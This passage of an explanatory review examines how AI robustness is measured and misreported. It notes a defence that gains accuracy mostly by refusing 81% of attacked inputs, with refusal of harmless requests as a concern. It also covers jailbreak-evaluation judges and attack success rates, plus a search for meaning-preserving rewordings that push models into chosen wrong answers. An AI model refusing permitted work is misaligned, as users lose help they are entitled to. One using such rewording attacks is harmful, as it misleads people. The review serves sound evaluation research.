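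This also removed a useful check on the tests. An attacker who can change an image without limit should be able to defeat any classifier, so if a defence appears to withstand such an attack, the test is faulty. A language model could withstand an attack with no limits simply because the attack was weak. A low attack success rate for a language model is therefore much weaker evidence of robustness than a high AutoAttack score for an image classifier.

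### Judges that disagree

Testers normally judge a model's responses automatically, either by searching for refusal phrases such as "I cannot help" or by using a second language model. Schwinn and colleagues cite tests in which language-model judges were often only slightly better than random guessing.

Erez and colleagues measured the effect of changing the judge in Garak, an open-source program that sends a model large batches of attack prompts and scores the replies. Most of Garak's judges follow fixed rules. The researchers collected about 23,000 replies from three models in 25 categories of attack, then compared the verdicts of Garak's judges with those of another language model, Grok-4.1. The verdicts differed on more than 5% of replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. In a category called "Misleading", they differed on 97%.

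Two judges can disagree on individual replies and still get the same attack success rate, because opposite errors can cancel. If one judge counts the first 50 of 100 attacks as successful and another counts the last 50, they disagree about every reply but both get a success rate of 50%. Erez and colleagues estimated that scores could be off by up to 33 percentage points in either direction, depending on the judge. They based this range on how often Grok-4.1 disagreed with another judge, so it is a maximum that assumes no cancelling.

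GPT-5.2 served as the reference for deciding which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, Garak's judges matched GPT-5.2's verdicts 72% of the time and Grok-4.1 matched them 89% of the time. The fixed rules did better in four categories, so the best choice of judge depends on the attack. A majority vote of three language models was slightly less accurate than Grok-4.1 alone.

These accuracies depend on GPT-5.2 labelling the replies correctly. The paper's first author labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them. In ten of the 14 disagreements, GPT-5.2 had counted a failed attack as a success. One person's labels are a weak standard to check against, but the gap between 72% and 89% is probably too large for these errors to explain.

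Beyer and colleagues found that judges' errors vary by attack and by model. They compared two widely used judges on 5.27 million replies and found biases of up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. In one comparison, the size of the judges' disagreement varied even among models all derived from Mistral 7B. With differences this large, changing the judge could reverse a comparison between two models, which wouldn't happen if the errors affected every model equally.

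Judge errors matter more when the tester allows many attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly labels 1% of refusals as successful attacks. If a model refuses all 100 attempts at a request and the errors are independent, there is a 63% chance that the judge labels at least one refusal a success, in which case the tester counts the request as broken.

Beyer and colleagues found other sources of noise. Jailbreak test sets typically have only 100 to 500 prompts. If 75 of 150 attacks succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%. In one experiment, they ran the same attack on the same model with small differences in message format, numerical precision and filtering. The success rate ranged from 71% to 85%, and it fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that come before a user's text.

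Beyer and colleagues also acknowledge arguments against their position. Language is ambiguous, so a perfectly objective measure of jailbreaking may not exist, and judges have been improving. Small tests are easier to run and can still detect large effects. That last point seems right for a defence that cuts the attack success rate from 90% to 10%, but a five-point lead on 150 prompts, scored by one unchecked judge, is not good evidence of a real difference. They suggest using several judges and checking about 100 replies by hand for each new attack or defence.

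### Robust factual accuracy

Schwinn and colleagues recommend dividing robustness into smaller problems with clearer measures. Factual questions with short answers suit this well, because a reference answer settles most disputes about correctness. Robust factual accuracy is the share of questions that a model answers correctly under every rewrite that preserves the meaning:

$$\text{robust factual accuracy}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the model answers }x'\text{ correctly for every }x'\in\mathcal{R}(x_i)\big]$$

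$\mathcal{R}(x_i)$ contains question $x_i$ and all its rewrites with the same meaning. It replaces the norm limit used for images.

Suppose a tester writes 100 questions and four rewordings of each. The model answers 80 correctly as first worded and 60 correctly under all five wordings. Its ordinary accuracy is 80%, and its robust factual accuracy is at most 60%, because a wording that nobody tried might cause more failures. Of the 40 questions it failed, it got 20 wrong as first worded and 20 wrong only when they were reworded.

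Average accuracy over the five wordings might not show this at all, since it could be anywhere from 64% to 92%. It would be 64% if the model answered each of the 20 fragile questions correctly only as first worded and always got the 20 others wrong. If it instead got each of these 40 questions wrong under just one wording, the average would be 92%.

The drop from 80 to 60 could be due to chance, because a model can answer the same question differently each time. If the model had an independent 7% chance of error each time it answered one of the 80 questions again, it would get only about 60 right on all four further attempts, even with the same wording. The tester should also ask each original question five times. If the model gets 78 questions right every time with the original wording but only 60 when the wording changes, the rewording caused most of the drop.

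Evaluators need to count abstentions separately from wrong answers. If a model answers the original question correctly but replies "I don't know" to a rewording, its robust factual accuracy falls although it has said nothing false. To measure false answers, evaluators can instead report the share of questions for which at least one wording produces a wrong answer, which is a worst-case version of the factual error rate.

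### Rewordings that cause false answers

Liang and colleagues searched for rewordings that make a model hallucinate. They argued that earlier attacks of this kind had not tested realistic questions, because some added gibberish, some told the model to answer falsely, and others changed the question's meaning, as in "24 = 3p".

Their search solves a text version of the problem that an image attacker solves:

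$$\max_{x}\ \log P(y^*\mid x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\text{SE}(x,x_0)=1,\quad\text{SC}(x)\le\gamma$$

$x_0$ is the original question, $x$ is a rewording and $y^*$ is a wrong answer that the researchers chose. $P(y^*\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives that answer to $x$. SE is 1 if the rewording means the same as the original. SC measures how unnatural the text is, and $\gamma$ is the limit on SC.

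One language model proposes rewordings and another checks their meaning. A rewording passes only if it and the original imply each other and have the same answer, and if it doesn't add or omit important information. The search, which needs no gradient, keeps the accepted rewordings that make the wrong answer most likely, then rewords those again.

The questions came from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. An attack succeeded only if the model chose a wrong option and also gave a false or unfaithful explanation for it. In the example above, a model that had correctly solved "24 = 2p" worked out 24/2 = 12 for the "doubling" version, then continued to a final answer of 8.

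Liang and colleagues counted a question as broken if at least one of 30 attempts succeeded. For most subjects and most of the models tested, their rewordings raised this attack success rate by around 20% over the original questions. The original questions also got 30 attempts each, so randomness in the replies does not explain the increase. The successful rewordings were longer and used more varied vocabulary than the originals. Llama models were the most likely to supply a false explanation after a wrong answer.

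The experiment shows that wording alone can cause hallucinations, but it covers only multiple-choice questions. Liang and colleagues did not test models that reason at length before answering, leaving them for future work. The result also depends on the model that checks whether a rewording keeps the question's meaning. If that model misses a subtle change, the rewording would wrongly count as a successful attack. The researchers report that human annotators largely agreed with their automated judges.

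### Do fragility and hallucination share a cause?

A model can hallucinate without being fragile. If it has learned the wrong date for a treaty, it may give that date however the question is worded. Still, several research teams have argued that the same property of neural networks causes both hallucination and fragility. A correlation between measurements of the two is weak evidence for this. An experiment that changes one and measures the effect on the other provides stronger evidence, though the change may still have affected both for separate reasons.

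Zhang and colleagues (2026), whose "neural uncertainty principle" was discussed earlier, treat adversarial fragility and hallucination as opposite extremes of the coupling between an input and its gradient, meaning how closely the two lists of numbers line up. In their account, image classifiers are fragile where this coupling is too strong, and language models hallucinate when it is too weak, because the prompt then puts too few limits on what the model can write.

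They tested this on images by hiding the parts of each image that contributed most to the coupling during training and penalising widely spread scores. One CIFAR-10-style network then had 62.71% accuracy under a basic gradient attack, but only 43.29% and 36.92% under the two Auto-PGD attacks from AutoAttack, so its robust accuracy is at most 36.92%. With the hiding step alone, accuracy under one of the Auto-PGD attacks was only 1.28%. Such large gaps between attacks can be a sign of gradient masking, and this experiment did not include an attack that works without gradients.

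The evidence for language models is correlational. Zhang and colleagues measured the coupling for 500 maths problems before the model began to answer. A panel of other language models then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination. Weak coupling predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.69 (95% confidence interval 0.58 to 0.79), where 0.5 is chance. A simpler measure, based on the gap between the model's top two scores, did almost as well at 0.685.

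They also used the coupling to choose among five wordings of each of 100 problems. This method found one of the best wordings for 83% of the problems, compared with 77% to 81% for three simpler measures. It might be useful in practice, but the result does not show that weak coupling causes hallucination, because the coupling may only indicate which questions are clearly worded.

Zhang and colleagues warn that, if the theory is right, reducing hallucination by forcing prompts to determine the reply more tightly could make language models more fragile, bringing them closer to image classifiers. Their language experiments did not test this because they measured existing models without retraining any.

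### Training that targets both problems

*Sensitivity Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* proposes a different link. A model whose answer changes easily should be uncertain, so the paper scores each input by

$$\text{SUA}(x)=S(x)-\lambda H(x),$$

where $S$ is the average change in the model's probabilities under small edits to the input, $H$ is its uncertainty about the answer and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. A high score marks an input on which the model is unstable but confident.

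The paper claims that lowering this score limits the worst-case error, but the proof has a gap because it replaces the largest change that any permitted edit can cause with the average change. The average can be tiny even if one edit completely changes the answer.

The experiments are interventions, because the researchers retrained models to reduce the score. On question answering, these were the results:

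| Training method | Accuracy | Accuracy on edited questions | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 74.2% | 61.8% | 14.2% |
| Adversarial training | 73.1% | 69.8% | 15.7% |
| Standard with temperature scaling | 74.2% | 61.8% | 7.1% |
| Proposed method | 74.8% | 73.1% | 5.8% |

The method improved both stability and calibration, but it has a separate component for each. Removing the one that rewards consistent answers reduced accuracy on edited questions to 68.1% and barely affected calibration. Removing the one that matches uncertainty to instability raised the calibration error to 7.9% and reduced accuracy on edited questions less, to 70.2%. These results fit the view that instability and poor calibration are partly separate problems at least as well as the view that they have a single cause. The experiments did not measure how often a model makes things up.

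*Hybrid Adversarial Defence for Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (Abouzaid, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines three defences for the language model Llama 3 8B. One rejects inputs that make the model very uncertain, one trains it to indicate when its uncertainty is high, and one removes the dominant pattern from its internal values. A small network selects the defence for each input. On FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark, accuracy rose from 51.76% to 95.10% on unaltered claims and from 24.46% to 89.38% under attack.

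These accuracies cover only the inputs that the model did not refuse, and it refused 81.11% of inputs under attack. It therefore answered about 17% of all attacked claims correctly and 2% wrongly, compared with 24% and about 76% for the undefended model. The paper also gives an attack success rate of 13.23%, which does not fit these figures if it is a share of all attacked claims. For someone who only needs to avoid wrong answers, the defense is a large improvement, but most of the improvement comes from abstention.

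The evidence for a gain is stronger on unaltered claims. The defended model refused 14.11% of them and classified about 82% of the full set correctly. The defence that removes the dominant pattern never refuses, and it alone raised accuracy to 81.65% on unaltered claims and 76.25% under attack. An intervention can therefore improve ordinary accuracy and robustness together. Abouzaid and colleagues infer from the higher accuracy that their system hallucinates less, but FEVER measures how well a model classifies claims, and a model that does this better does not necessarily invent less when it writes freely. They also chose three different defences because they expected each to make different errors, which does little to support the idea of a single cause.

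Models that answer questions about images allow a more direct test. Developers can replace the image encoder, which converts a picture into numbers for the language model, with one trained to resist attack. They can then measure object hallucination with POPE, a 2023 benchmark made up of questions about whether a picture contains particular objects, some of which are absent.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) made this replacement in a model called LLaVA for *Robust CLIP*. LLaVA did worse on POPE with robust encoders than with the ordinary one, and the size of the loss depended on how the encoder had been trained. *Double Visual Defense* (2025), which trained both the encoder and the combined model against attacks, reported fewer hallucinations than earlier robust models. If fragility to small changes in pixels were a main cause of object hallucination, the robust encoders should have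 reduced it on ordinary pictures. The increase in hallucination looks more like the usual drop in accuracy from robust training, in which the encoder loses some of the detail the language model needs to tell what is in the picture.

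## How non-specialists read robustness scores

The best-documented case of non-specialists working with robust accuracy is a 2021 forecasting contest. Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to know how fast professional forecasters expected AI to improve, so his research group commissioned six questions. *AI Forecasting* (2021), a repost of his announcement, lists two geopolitical questions, including one on how the largest Chinese and American machine-learning experiments would compare, and four questions about future capabilities.

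Each capability question asked for the best score any system would have reached on a benchmark by June 30 of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The four benchmarks were MATH (competition problems for high-school students), MMLU (the multiple-choice test that Liang and colleagues used for their rewordings), Something Something v2 (video recognition) and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10.

The 60 to 70 participants came through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They had to give a probability distribution as well as a best guess. The prize pool was $5,000 per benchmark, spread over the four years, so the average participant stood to earn about $20 per question.

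The first results came in 2022:

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Difference in points | Errors, compared with the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 | 43% fewer |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 | 24% fewer |
| Something Something v2 | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 | 9% fewer |
| CIFAR-10 robust accuracy | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 | 13% more |

The MATH and MMLU results fell outside the forecasters' 90% credible intervals, the ranges they considered 90% likely to contain the result. The other two fell inside, though towards the edges.

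Robust accuracy seems not to have improved that year. The 66.6% matches the top score on the leaderboard that Croce and colleagues printed, which belonged to a network from March 2021, so the record had probably not changed since before the contest began.

Steinhardt found this "somewhat worrying". He thought it suggested that capabilities were progressing quickly while "safety properties are progressing slowly".

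### The later rounds

Steinhardt's 2023 review covered only MATH and MMLU. The best MATH score had risen to 69.6%. The forecasters had predicted 21% for 2023 when the contest began, but Hypermind's participants had since updated their forecasts, and the result fell within their new range. The best MMLU score, 86.4%, was again far above the forecast range.

He does not appear to have published a 2023 result for robust accuracy, or any results for 2024 and 2025, but other figures give a fair idea of them. McAleese (2024) notes in *Stephen McAleese's Shortform* that OpenAI's o1 model reached about 95% on MATH in September 2024, whereas the contest forecast for June 2025 was about 50%. A gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored about 90%. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 record of 73.71% probably still stood in June 2025, since Bunzel found no newer network in RobustBench.

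Between mid-2022 and mid-2025, the best system's error rate on MATH problems fell from about 50% to 5% or less, while the best network's error rate on CIFAR-10 images under attack fell from 33.4% to 26.3%.

### Were safety properties progressing slowly?

Steinhardt's conclusion combines three claims: that capabilities were improving quickly, that robust accuracy was improving slowly, and that robust accuracy can serve as a proxy for safety properties in general.

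The claim about capabilities has held up well, although the 2022 evidence for it was more fragile than it looked. The 50.3% score on MATH came out on the day the forecasts resolved, and the previous record was about 7%. If the deadline had been one day earlier, MATH would have fallen 5.7 points short of its forecast, more than robust accuracy did, and it would have been false to say that only the robustness benchmark disappointed.

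Later forecasts show the same pattern as the 2022 result, at least up to 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* examined 2022 predictions on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found that both experts and experienced forecasters had underestimated AI progress. The errors may have been getting smaller by then. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, the median forecasts in a separate survey were mostly close to the 2025 results, except on Cybench, a cybersecurity test, where they were 20 points too low.

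The evidence that robust accuracy was improving slowly is a single score at a single date. If each forecast were equally likely to be too high or too low, and the four benchmarks were independent, exactly one benchmark would fall short of its forecast in a quarter of such contests, and it would be the robustness benchmark in one contest out of 16. The result is suggestive but not strong evidence, particularly because nobody had specified this pattern beforehand.

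Whether a result counts as slower progress than expected also depends on the forecast. If the participants had predicted 65%, the same 66.6% would have counted as faster progress than expected. Steinhardt wondered whether the prizes were too small to attract much effort, and whether Hypermind's software had forced some participants to give narrower ranges than they wanted. To address these worries, he paid a group with a strong record about $2,500 for a second forecast. That group also underestimated progress on MATH, where the 2022 result was already around the 75th percentile of its forecast for 2026. He did not offer a similar check for robust accuracy.

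A record can also go unbroken because few people are trying to beat it. Progress on MATH and MMLU came largely from general language models, in which companies were investing enormous sums. CIFAR-10 robustness had no comparable commercial push. RobustBench has no network newer than 2024, which looks more like the result of researchers moving on to other problems than of two years of failed attempts. A lack of effort might also worry people concerned about safety, but it wouldn't show how hard the problem is.

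The claim that robust accuracy represents safety is the weakest of the three. The 2021 announcement presented all four of its questions, including the one on robustness, as questions about future capabilities. A year later, the same benchmark was described as a measure of safety. Both descriptions have some basis. Ordinary gains in image recognition can raise robust accuracy, and they account for part of the 2024 record network's lead over the 2021 leader.

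The score also covers very little of what people mean by AI safety. Gilmer and colleagues doubted that progress against small pixel changes made even image classifiers more secure against real attackers. The score is even less related to whether a chatbot refuses to help with a crime or admits that it doesn't know something, and the contest had no benchmark for either.

### The case for Steinhardt's reading

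Steinhardt did have grounds for treating robustness as a safety problem. He wrote a paper with Dan Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini and John Schulman to make the case for safety research to other machine-learning researchers. As summarised in *Alignment Newsletter #167* (Alignment Newsletter Podcast), the paper lists robustness first among concrete technical safety problems and defines it as resilience to adversaries and unusual situations. By that definition, CIFAR-10 robust accuracy measures a small part of a recognised safety problem.

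Comparing these forecasts across benchmarks is also fairer than comparing forecasts from different sources, because all four questions had the same platform, deadlines and payment rules. If forecasters were generally too cautious about AI progress, they should have underestimated robust accuracy too, but they overestimated it. One participant later guessed that Hypermind's charts of current scores had drawn less informed forecasters towards low predictions. If so, it is more surprising that the forecasts for robust accuracy were too high.

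The gap persisted afterwards. Robust accuracy took until 2023 or 2024 to pass the 70.4% forecast for June 2022, while MATH was nearly solved by September 2024. The CIFAR-10 record is still well below the estimated human score of about 90%.

Perhaps the best argument for worrying is that accurate networks aren't automatically robust, as ordinary CIFAR-10 networks show. If other safety properties behave the same way, they will lag behind whenever developers work only on capabilities. But we can't tell from a CIFAR-10 score whether they do.

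The contest supports only the narrow conclusion that one property safety researchers care about, and that ordinary training does not supply, improved more slowly than forecasters expected in the year to June 2022. The conclusion that became popular is broader. Steinhardt was right to hedge with "somewhat" and "suggests".

### How commentators repeated the claim

Several writers repeated the conclusion, some without the hedges. *Jacob Steinhardt*, a page in an unofficial index of the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, reproduces two passages about the 2022 results. In one, Steinhardt contrasts progress on capabilities with progress on robustness and concludes that safety properties "may be behind schedule". The other is the blog's own summary: "AI is progressing faster than forecasters expected, safety is going slower. Uh oh." The summary omits the word "robustness", and neither passage mentions images.

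The claim also came up in a debate about human extinction. Between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 "superforecasters" (people with strong forecasting records) and 89 experts estimated catastrophic risks and tried to persuade one another. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and Rose Hadshar collected those about AI in an article written with the institute. One argument for taking AI risk seriously was that AI safety was progressing more slowly than AI development. As evidence, a team cited the Hypermind contest, where forecasters had underestimated progress on most benchmarks but overestimated it on "the single benchmark somewhat related to AI safety".

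That team was careful to call the result "isolated, but illustrative", and "somewhat related" is a fair description. But its summary doesn't mention that the benchmark used 32 × 32 pixel photographs of animals and vehicles. It is unclear how much influence the argument had. The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%, and the AI experts' was 3%.

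In a later online discussion, someone asked for a link to the "safety predictions" that another participant had mentioned. A third person traced them to the footnote with the team's argument, and from there to Steinhardt's article, and could find no others. The participant who had mentioned them confirmed that he meant the article, so "safety predictions" referred to a single forecast about one image benchmark.

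The forecasters were asked about a particular benchmark, and their forecast was off by only 3.8 points. The label then changed from "CIFAR-10 robust accuracy" to "robustness", then "safety properties", then "safety", each broader than the last. Nothing in this trail suggests that anyone confused robust accuracy with how often a system states falsehoods.

Another forecaster in the tournament used the contest more cautiously, citing the MATH result as a warning not to underestimate future progress. This use stays close to what the contest measured, which was how well people predict benchmark scores.

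### An 88% hallucination rate

A clearer misreading concerns a factual metric, the hallucination rate in AA-Omniscience. *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, described this rate as "incorrect answers divided by total answers", then reported an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88% for Gemini 3 Pro Preview.

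Those two figures add up to 142%, so they cannot both be shares of all answers. Reading "total answers" as the questions that the model attempted does not resolve the problem. Every correct answer is an attempt, so if the model answered 54% of all questions correctly, at most 46% of its attempts could be wrong.

The 88% is a share of only the questions that the model did not answer correctly, which for Gemini were 46% of the total. Since 88% of 46% is about 40%, the model gave wrong answers to about 40% of all questions, less than half the share that the newsletter's description implies.

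The article contained the means to catch the mistake. It explained that the benchmark's main score adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for false ones and ignores refusals, and it gave the scores of both Gemini and Claude Opus 4.5. The two readings of the hallucination rate predict very different scores:

| | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 54% | 43% |
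| Hallucination rate | 88% | 58% |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | about 40% | about 33% |
| Score if the rate is a share of all answers | −34 | −15 |
| Score with the benchmark's own definition | about 13 or 14 | about 10 |
| Score in the article | 13 | 10 |

Such an error is easy to miss in the figures for Claude. Claude left about a quarter of the questions without an answer that was plainly right or wrong, but its accuracy of 43% and hallucination rate of 58% add up to 101%, which looks like a rounding difference in a model that answers everything.

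The misreading also distorts the comparison between the models. Someone who took the rates as shares of all answers would think that Gemini gave false answers 30 percentage points more often than Claude, when the real difference is about seven points. Among the answers graded right or wrong, both models had an error rate of about 43%, but Gemini attempted more of the questions.

DeepLearning.AI, which published the article, knows the subject well. It teaches machine learning, and the article disclosed that its founder, Andrew Ng, had invested in Artificial Analysis. The metric's name probably contributed to the mistake. "Hallucination rate" sounds like the share of all answers that are hallucinations, because most everyday rates, such as a train line's cancellation rate, are shares of everything counted.

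Readers can misread "robust accuracy" in a different way. It is a percentage of all test images, as they would expect, but the name leaves out the perturbation set, so a reader who sees "73.71% robust accuracy" can't tell from those words which changes the attacker could make.

### What laws and standards mean by "robust"

Officials use "robustness" more broadly than RobustBench does, and tend to put adversarial examples under another heading. Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Its robustness requirement covers resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and it lists adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

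A RobustBench score is evidence about one kind of cyberattack, so a manufacturer that offered it as proof of robustness under Article 15 would be addressing the wrong part of the Article. For faults such as a dirty lens or a failing sensor, a corruption test like ImageNet-C is more relevant. The Article requires "appropriate" levels but sets no numerical threshold that a score on either test would have to meet.

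These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates for high-risk systems as December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028, depending on the type of system.

*The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety*, an essay from The AI Research Center, compares terms from the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. In the framework, robustness is the ability to maintain performance under a range of circumstances, including unexpected ones. Reliability means performing as required, without failure, for a specified period and under specified conditions. Safety means not endangering life, health, property or the environment. Security and resilience are separate characteristics, and the framework mentions adversarial examples there, as a security concern.

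NIST's broad definition of robustness includes failures that involve no attacker. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, using procedures meant to resemble the original ones. Accuracy still fell by about 3% to 15% on CIFAR-10 and 11% to 14% on ImageNet. Under NIST's definition, that drop is a lack of robustness, but a robust accuracy score on the original test images could not have revealed it.

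NIST's 2025 taxonomy of adversarial machine learning is the closest official text for the narrow sense of robustness. It classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, much as a threat model does for a robustness benchmark. In another document, NIST uses "robustness" to mean performance in varied circumstances, so a reader who knows only one of the two could easily misinterpret a score.

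*The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety* acknowledges that no arrangement of these terms is generally accepted. Some engineers treat robustness as a part of reliability, and some researchers, including Steinhardt, use "safety" broadly enough to include adversarial robustness. Confusion starts when one group repeats the other's figures without their definitions.

The essay also gives an example of how a system can be robust without being truthful. A language model may give the same false answer to a question whether or not the question contains spelling errors. It would score perfectly on a test that only compares its answers with each other. It would fail on robust accuracy, which requires correct answers, but many figures labelled "robustness" do not require them.

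### What is known about lay understanding

No published survey or interview study seems to have asked lay readers, journalists or officials what they think "robust" means when it describes an AI system. The cases above are therefore examples and don't show how common such misreadings are. They also record only what people wrote. The blogger who wrote that safety was "going slower" may have known exactly which benchmark the claim was based on and left it out for brevity.

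*The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety* opens with a university committee that receives an evaluation headed "robust, reliable, safe" and backed by a single benchmark score. The essay offers this plausible scene as an illustration, not a real event.

Researchers could easily test how non-specialists read robustness scores. They could show people the sentence "This classifier has a robust accuracy of 74%" and ask whether the classifier could still mislabel every picture turned sideways, whether it could be 99% confident in its mistakes, and whether a stronger attack might lower the figure next year. The correct answer to all three is yes, so the share of people who answer no would directly measure the misunderstanding. Half of the participants could see a version that also defines the perturbation set, to test whether the definition helps.

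### Questions to ask of a robustness figure

*The Difference Between Robustness, Reliability, and Safety* recommends that a claim of robustness should identify the original behaviour, the type and severity of the disturbance, the metric, the threshold for success, the versions of the model and software, and the test conditions. Few headlines have room for all that. A reader can still look for the answers to these questions:

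- What could change, and by how much? The contest's 66.6% is for changes to pixel values in small photographs.
- Did anyone search for the most damaging change? Random noise and ordinary typos do not amount to a search.
- What counted as a failure? If a judge decided, did anyone check its verdicts?
- What is the figure a share of? Two percentages that should describe separate parts of the same total, such as right and wrong answers, cannot add up to more than 100%. That check alone exposes the 88% error.
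- How hard did the testers try? For an image classifier, this means the strength of the attacks, and for jailbreaks, also the number of attempts per request.
- How does the model do when nobody attacks it? For a classifier, look for standard accuracy, and for a chatbot, the share of harmless requests that it refuses.
- Is the comparison like for like, with the same limit, version of the test and judge? A claim of slow or fast progress also needs a starting point, and a claim that progress was slower than expected needs to say who expected what.
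- Would the tested change occur where people use the system? A camera on a car mostly faces rain, dirt and painted-over signs, not precise changes to every pixel.
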